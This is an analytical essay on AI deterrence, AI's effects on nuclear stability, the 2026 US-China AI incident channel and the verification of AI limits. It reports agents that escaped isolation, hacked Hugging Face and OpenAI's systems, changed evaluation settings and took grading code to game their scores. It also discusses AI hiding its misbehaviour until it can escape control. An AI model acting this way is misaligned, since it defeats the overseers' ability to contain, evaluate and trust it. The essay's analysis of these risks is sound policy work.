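In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the AI data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence for AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It goes roughly as follows:

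1. A country with the only superintelligence could invent weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on a promise not to use them. If it lost control of the system, they would be in danger anyway.
2. Rivals can disrupt such a project. It needs data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily, AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
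3. A government that tries to get superintelligence alone must therefore expect sabotage. The main activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.
4. Sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. Beyond that, a government might threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.
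5. Because each side expects this, neither tries to get superintelligence alone, and both have a reason to accept limits and inspections. The arrangement has to last only some years, until they can replace it with something more stable.

Under the proposal, governments would also discuss in advance which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying those centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

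Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike both leading AI powers, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The Cold War rivals avoided direct war because neither could carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM requires that both sides can.

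MAIM also involves a good deal of compellence. A threat against a project nobody has started is deterrence, but companies are already automating AI research, so a demand that they stop is compellence, as is a demand to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja write that reluctant states could be "pressured through deterrence" into cooperating, but in Schelling's terms such pressure is compellence.

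### How MAIM compares with nuclear deterrence

A missile launch is a single event, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step seems worth a war. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that full automation is about the latest point at which anyone could draw the line. An earlier line is hard to define, because a model that improves at ordinary programming also improves at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that a line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat. This example is a fair defence of vague lines, but AI companies approach MAIM's line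 by improving their products, whereas nobody shuts down another country's power grid in the course of ordinary business.

Nuclear deterrence requires a government to know who attacked it, while MAIM requires it to know which rival is about to reach superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways a government could get this wrong. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that the rival was racing to superintelligence, or it might miss a rival's better algorithm. Work spread across many laboratories and sites would be even harder to track.

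Critics also object that the victim may not know who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This answer is only partly convincing, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a bug learns nothing from the failed training run, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country.

Nuclear deterrence becomes more stable as weapons become harder to destroy, but MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to damage. A country that protected its data centres against thieves would therefore also weaken MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made sabotage infeasible, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

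Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse, hide and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Resilience makes more sense than MAIM if AI improves in many small and uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, because no single step would decide the contest. But if a sudden leap is possible, or a rival might lose control of its system, well-protected data centres would leave everyone else with no good way to intervene.

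It is also doubtful that sabotage would work well enough. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. Developers can also restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games Abecassis knows of, American and Chinese players slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

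The threat of delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 times what the project costs, and sabotage only ruins the project. A government that stops gets nothing, so continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage is at least 99 per cent likely to succeed. If that likelihood is only 80 per cent, the saboteur must also threaten a further punishment, imposed after it has stopped the project, equal to about 24 times the project's cost. Abecassis likewise expects that MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, which is more likely to escalate. The required threat would be smaller if leaders feared losing control of what they built, because success would then be worth less to them.

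A government must also be willing to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. Nuclear weapons would then protect a country trying to overturn the existing order as well as one defending it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, would have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions if it carried on regardless. They also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, since governments that fear for their survival will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has proposed a doctrine. They are right that fear gives governments this motive,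 but MAIM would have both sides prepare their sabotage in advance. Arnold describes in the AI Frontiers essay how this could add to that fear, because a government that thinks it is close to superintelligence expects an attack and so has a reason to attack first.

Nuclear rivals agree on who the aggressor is when one of them launches a missile, but the two sides in a dispute over AI may not. Hendrycks and Khoja regard an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence, while critics at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people currently see training an AI system as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable.

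An agreed ban would largely settle the question. Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where a violation would be easier to see and stop. Threats work best when they protect an existing arrangement, as they would here. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium of this kind, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. However, governments would first have to agree on the ban, and the MIRI essay suggests studying not only threats but also inducements such as benefit-sharing, in which those who hold back receive part of the technology's gains.

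### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

AI might weaken nuclear deterrence before anyone builds a superintelligence. A country that wanted to attack without suffering retaliation could try to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable communications between the rival's leaders and forces, or shoot down any missiles that survived.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, more than physics, has kept countries from neutralising a rival's nuclear weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. A country whose AI did most of the engineering might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold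 by the mid-2030s. The country ahead in AI could then afford satellites that searched the oceans for submarines, underwater drones that followed them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think second-strike forces will probably survive. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A country can also protect its forces cheaply with netting over roads, decoy trucks and recordings of submarine noise played underwater. An attacker has to find nearly the whole force at the same moment and cannot rehearse. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of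 destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the chance for each is 95 per cent, the chance of destroying all of them is below 1 per cent. A breakthrough in detection could be more dangerous than these figures imply, because a method that finds one submarine may find them all.

An attacker might also settle for less than complete success. The United States has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic specialists reply that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be devastating, and that threatening the other nine-tenths makes war more likely.

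Pimpale's scenario requires one country to keep a large lead in AI long enough to build all this equipment, and its rivals could watch much of the construction. Such a lead looks unlikely while American and Chinese developers are only months apart, though a sudden acceleration in AI research could change that. Winter-Levy also notes that software could find mobile launchers in data the United States already collects, and other countries might not realise it. But according to the Modern War Institute article, AI will probably also help countries hide their nuclear forces, for example by running underwater drones that imitate submarines. The article also suggests that any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise, which might discourage an attack.

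A country can become more dangerous merely because it fears losing its deterrent. It may build more warheads, or it may raise the risk of accidental war by preparing to launch on warning or letting junior commanders decide when to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to take such risks with automation, while vulnerable ones may be tempted to. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

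So the nuclear balance may become less stable even if Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right about the technology. It would also become harder to separate from the AI race. Pimpale lists sabotage of the leader's AI among the options for a country that sees its deterrent weakening, but the country would have to act before the leader had trained systems good enough to design the new weapons. A treaty could limit interceptors, satellites or the compute used for military research. Pimpale doubts the leader would sign one, since only its rival would gain. This seems too pessimistic, because the leader would also be safer if its rival did not keep missiles so ready to launch that a false alarm could set them off. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they set no limits on AI that could find submarines or design interceptors.

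## How a danger becomes visible to rivals at once

Two governments that would both gain from restraint may still race, because neither knows how the other sees the danger. Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 20 per cent and expects some benefit if a rival succeeds safely. In the model used earlier, it should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will. If two governments have privately reached this view, but each sees only a 60 per cent chance that the other has, both will race.

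A government may race even when it knows that its rival sees the danger. Suppose American leaders are sure that Chinese leaders see the danger, but think the Chinese doubt that the Americans do. The Americans will expect China to race, since China has no reason to count on American restraint, so they will race too. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An event that both rivals watch can make a danger common knowledge between them, while a secret intelligence report cannot.

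### From Hiroshima to the hotline

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and afterwards nobody could doubt what such a weapon did to a city. The forum post *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* argues that this vivid example helped prevent a later nuclear war, because leaders who had never seen a city destroyed this way would have found it easier to start one. Its author admits he did no research on the question. The idea is plausible, and the norm against nuclear use probably owes something to the survivors' testimony, but the effect was slow. American occupation authorities censored reporting from both cities for years. Meanwhile, negotiations over international control failed, and Stalin concluded from the bombings that he needed a bomb too.

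The American and Soviet governments saw the same destruction in 1945, but only the United States had the atomic bomb, so it saw an advantage while the Soviet Union saw a threat. Neither yet faced a war in which both sides would use nuclear weapons.

That changed after the Soviet test of 1949 and the hydrogen bombs that followed. Testing also alarmed people far from any war. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Protests against testing spread, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate a ban in 1958, but they still had no treaty in 1962.

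In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and ordered a naval blockade. For the next six days, both governments faced the same danger, and each had good evidence that the other was frightened. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on the ends of a knotted rope, and might tighten the knot until nobody could untie it. The letter took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. On 28 October Khrushchev had his acceptance of a settlement read out on Moscow radio, because the usual diplomatic route was too slow.

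On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. France and China refused to join, and the superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

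The missile crisis helped bring about these measures because Kennedy and Khrushchev had each seen the other back away from war, and neither had to guess any longer whether his rival understood the danger. It was not the only cause. Diplomats had been working on a test ban for years, people already objected to fallout, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West.

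### What the near misses show

The large number of near misses may be reassuring. Baum and colleagues' list contains 60 incidents. If each had carried an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 0.9^60, or about 0.2 per cent. At 5 per cent per incident, it would have been about 5 per cent, and at 1 per cent, about 55 per cent. A typical incident was therefore probably much less dangerous than it looks in hindsight. Something seems to have pushed events away from war, perhaps leaders' fear or officers' distrust of their own alarms.

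People who credit luck reply that the incidents were not equally dangerous. Suppose 58 of the 60 were harmless, and the other two each carried the one in three risk that Kennedy saw in the Cuban crisis. The chance of surviving both would be about 44 per cent, so the record does not rule this out. Even strong pressure away from war leaves substantial total risk if incidents keep happening. Sixty incidents in 81 years is about three every four years. If each carried a 1 per cent risk of war, the total would be roughly 0.7 per cent a year, higher than any of the forecasts in the earlier table.

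The same incident can support either view. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. But Petrov's superiors might have had the same doubts, and ground radar would soon have shown that nothing was coming. We can infer from the arithmetic that most incidents were probably well contained, but we can infer very little about the worst two or three.

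Most near misses also did little to encourage cooperation, because the rival did not know about them. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, and the nuclear torpedo of 1962 became widely known only in 2002. The false alarm of November 1979 was an exception. Newspapers reported it within days, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain.

### Why AI gives a less clear warning

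Some people are optimistic about AI for a similar reason. They argue that if worsening accidents come before any catastrophe, companies and governments will not continue as before, just as the superpowers did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have helped. Pessimists compare AI with climate change, where governments have known of the danger for decades and still find it costly to act. Which comparison is better depends largely on the kind of warning AI produces.

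Specialists who watch the same AI system misbehave often disagree about what it means. Suppose one government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 30 per cent. If they then see an event that is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it is not, their estimates should rise to about 10 and 46 per cent, which leaves them further apart. An event a thousand times as likely if the danger is real would bring both estimates above 98 per cent. Hiroshima was that kind of evidence about the effects of the bomb, but most evidence about AI is closer to the weaker kind.

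Some harms from AI may also be too gradual to produce a single event. The CISAC article cites disinformation and political polarisation as disruption that has already begun. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. The warning is fair, but slow harms give rivals no single moment when they can see each other's alarm. Nuclear winter suggests that modelling a harm before it happens could help. Nobody has seen a nuclear winter, but American and Soviet scientists both modelled it in the 1980s, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that their results had been a great stimulus to act.

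More worrying, the worst AI failure might come without a smaller one first. A system that had the goal of escaping human control, and understood its situation, would have a reason to behave well until it could expect to succeed. The systems people caught would be the weak or careless ones. Developers who trained away the misbehaviour they found might remove its cause, or might only teach the next system to hide it better. On the other hand, developers run systems of varying ability, often in large numbers, so some may well act too early, as some did in July 2026.

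### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

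The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. According to an OpenAI account quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", a term for a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. The incident fits the usual account of why alignment is difficult, since the agents sought information about their score in a way their developer did not want. They broke into another company's computers but, as far as METR could tell, had no wish to hurt anyone.

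The break-in was better evidence than most. An outside group could count the agents and study their reasoning, and the developer accepted that the incident was serious. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so a sceptic can say that a company failed to contain a tool that was doing roughly what the test encouraged. California stressed the company's failure when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). On that reading, the remedy is better containment at one American company, and the Chinese government need not conclude anything about its own companies.

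The July break-in also showed that hundreds of agents could carry out a hack together, which a military might find attractive. It gave rival governments a reason to want the technology, as Hiroshima did for Stalin, but also a reason to hold back, because it showed that the technology's owners could not control it. Each government could choose which reason to take seriously.

### What the two governments agreed

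About two months later, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the idea with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported plans for an emergency hotline and a shared understanding of major risks, including runaway AI agents. This suggests the break-in influenced the talks, though the published wording on the channel does not mention it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's commerce ministry as saying the two sides had already held a first AI dialogue during their September trade talks.

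On 24 September Trump said that AI would be a big topic at the summit, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The United States and China then announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Trump prefers that name for all artificial intelligence, so the American wording does not limit the dialogue to systems far better than humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the name.

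The agreement left most of the substance for later. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the two sides still had to settle:

- which incidents a government must report
- how quickly it must report them
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report.

According to the commentary, the two countries also had no common definition of a major risk or a serious loss of control. It gave a good reason to collect incident reports, which is that nobody can learn how the danger is changing without them.

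Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and leaves both countries free to develop AI as they like. Lonergan therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. This classification seems right, and the 1963 hotline was also a confidence-building measure.

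### Shenzhen and the missing dialogue

On 29 September, days after the agreement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Bessent sounded more willing. In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

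Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules, which he thought might hold back innovation, and that Xi wanted people to keep control of AI. Xi also said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump then told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. It also noted that Washington had tightened limits on AI chip sales to China three days before the meeting.

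It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions neither a session nor the incident channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. The White House had promised only an "exchange" by November, so it could count the leaders' conversation as that exchange, but the conversation settled none of the open questions about incident reports.

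Trump and Xi have now discussed AI dangers more than once, but neither can be confident about what the other believes. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) points out that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and his statements between September and November were inconsistent. Xi has been more consistent in public, but Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. An American official can easily read Xi's appeals for safety as an attempt to slow the United States, which leads in AI, and a Chinese official can read new chip controls as an attempt to slow China.

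### The AI channel and the 1963 hotline

The headline on *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the new channel to a nuclear hotline. The table compares the two.

| | Hotline of 1963 | AI incident channel of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event beforehand | A crisis that endangered both countries | A break-in by one American company's agents |
| Form | A signed memorandum with a technical annex | Matching passages in two official statements |
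| Users | The two heads of government | No public details |
| Purpose | Messages in any emergency | Alerts about AI incidents, with no agreed definition |
| Equipment | Teleprinters, a cable route and a radio backup | No public details |
| Start | Ten weeks after signature | Still in preparation over six weeks after the announcement |
| Who usually learns of the danger first | A government | A company |
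| Limits on the technology | None, though the test ban followed within seven weeks | None |

The entry on the AI channel's start relies on Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that the US and China were still setting up the channel.

The hotline could be simple because it left its use to the leaders' judgement. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during a war in which Moscow supported Israel's opponents. American carrier aircraft took off to help, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet government where they were going. An AI channel could serve the same purpose, even if the two governments disagreed about AI risk. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank in July, Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack, and a prompt message that they had escaped might have prevented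 retaliation. But Beijing would have had to believe the message, and a government that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to send the same one.

Governments will be harder to persuade to report accidents that the other side has not noticed. A report of escaped agents reveals a weakness in security and something about how advanced a project is, and under a doctrine like MAIM it might invite sabotage. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at its Chernobyl nuclear plant until a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. Many AI accidents would leave no such trace abroad, and even the government of the country where they happened might not know about them unless a company told it.

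An American-Soviet agreement of September 1971 is in some ways a closer precedent than the hotline. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The agreement settled two questions that are still open for AI, which incidents to report and how quickly, without setting any penalty for failing to report. But it came eight years after the hotline, and the incidents it covered were easier to define, since a detonation is a much clearer event than a loss of control over software.

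A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If they carry out the memorandum, it might help with AI incidents too, because military commanders would probably hear early about one that looked like a cyberattack.

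Abiri argues in Caixin that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a start, and it could do more than the channel to make the danger common knowledge. If Chinese engineers reproduced an American failure in one of their own models, neither government would have to take the other's word for the danger or wait for a disaster. But some tests good enough to expose a dangerous ability would also teach a rival how to develop it.

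## Checking that a promise is kept

Arms inspectors can also learn more than their hosts want them to. Nuclear negotiators reduced this risk by having inspectors count objects and materials that reveal little else.

### What nuclear inspectors count

New START limited missiles, bombers, launchers and deployed warheads. Twice a year, each side sent the other an inventory that gave every missile and bomber its own identification number. Inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to check it. At a missile base, they chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose so they could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Satellites did much of the remaining checking, because silos and submarine bases are too big to hide. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so there were none for nearly six of the treaty's 15 years.

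Inspectors needed instruments for some counts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked identical from outside but carried different sets of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

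The IAEA counts nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors check a plant's books much as an auditor would. If the plant began the year with 1,000 kilograms, received 300 and shipped 280, it should have 1,020 left, and it must explain any shortfall. Scher and colleagues note that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

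This accounting has gaps. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, inspectors cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA also missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme in the 1980s because it inspected only the sites that Iraq declared. Nuclear verification has still mostly worked, because cheating takes a lot of equipment, material and time, which gives inspectors and spies several chances to notice.

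### Reassurance and secrecy

Rivals rarely agree to arm less, even though it would save them money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the risks of inspection. Inspectors need enough access to show that a country is keeping its promise, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to reassure one side is no more than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviet Union had a similar fear in 1946, that inspectors would pick out bombing targets.

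*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies allow a deal, based on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is everywhere. The table shows roughly where nuclear weapons and AI fall on both measures.

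| | Telling military from civilian use | Place in the wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads and long-range missiles | Easy | Almost none |
| Uranium enrichment | Fairly easy, by measuring the uranium | Confined to the nuclear industry |
| Large groups of AI chips | Hard, though the buildings are easy to see | Large and growing |
| AI models and research | Very hard | Spreading into most industries |

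An agreement covering all of AI would be close to the worst case for verification, because inspectors would need a lot of access and would see a lot that was unrelated to the agreement. But an agreement can be narrower. Under a ban on superintelligence, inspectors would mainly have to tell very large training runs from other computing, which is easier than telling a military model from a civilian one.

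### Counting chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips from a very concentrated industry. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them.

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The MIRI draft agreement would ban new runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. To make these limits checkable, governments would have to do four things:

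- Within 120 days, they would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022) into declared sites, and they would update the register every 90 days.
- They would let inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and halt production wherever inspectors could not do so.
- They would accept cameras, inspectors, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic at the declared sites. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.
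- They would allow interviews with people who used to do the banned research, and auditors inside the organisations most likely to continue it.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

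Small errors in the register could matter, as they do with plutonium. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s and governments account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 200,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about six days if someone brought them together unnoticed. Hiding that many would be very hard, but 10,000 could do the same work in about four months.

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to running existing models. But models now do a growing share of AI research, so it is no longer safe to assume, as Scher and colleagues did in their draft, that running existing models could not bring superintelligence much closer. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the models were working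 on, and from outside the building a customer's programming job looks much like an AI company's research.

### Auditors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, most of which companies already keep. They could also question staff and use AI agents to search the files. Auditors could then check rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unattended or a ban on letting them start training runs. To look for hidden projects, the two governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips in declared projects, then check satellite images and electricity use.

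Choussat and Khoja expect the loss of secrets to do little harm, because rivals can get them anyway. Staff change jobs and publish their findings, spies can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can steal the rest. If this were true of everything auditors saw, it would remove most of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

AI companies still behave as if their secrets were worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR still saw that evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions, so a trusted auditor can check a company without giving away its secrets. But a rival government's auditors can do harm without publishing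 anything. They would also learn how a company protects its data centres, which would help a government planning sabotage.

Independent auditors might be easier to accept. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which auditors to trust. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that auditors inside companies should be enough to enforce American rules on American companies, but that an agreement with China would also need equipment such as devices that monitor network traffic. A government can tamper with its own chips or build undeclared data centres more easily than a company can. If nobody prepares such equipment in advance, each country might have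 to switch off most of its AI chips until inspectors could check them.

Defining what the auditors should measure is also hard. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute used to make AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that the basic method could not reliably verify this cut, because a company could mislabel its research or run it on someone else's chips. They think the error could be about 6 per cent with extra checks. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that cheated could still do nearly a third more research than the rules allowed.

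### Whether chips resemble uranium

In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Nuclear export controls work because nobody can build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American controls. Chinese companies may eventually make equally good chips, and the controls give them more reason to try. Better algorithms can also make up for worse chips, and people can copy an algorithm any number of times.

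Baker (2023) is more hopeful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Engineers would first need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what else is on them. Governments would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could complete it quickly once they had the political will.

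The two sides are partly answering different questions. Horowitz and Kahn ask whether controls could stop useful AI from spreading, and they are probably right that controls could not. Baker asks whether rivals could check each other's compliance with a limit on the largest projects, which is much easier because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Chips also have one advantage over uranium. They become outdated within a few years, so a hidden stock loses much of its value, while uranium-235 from the 1950s would still work in a bomb.

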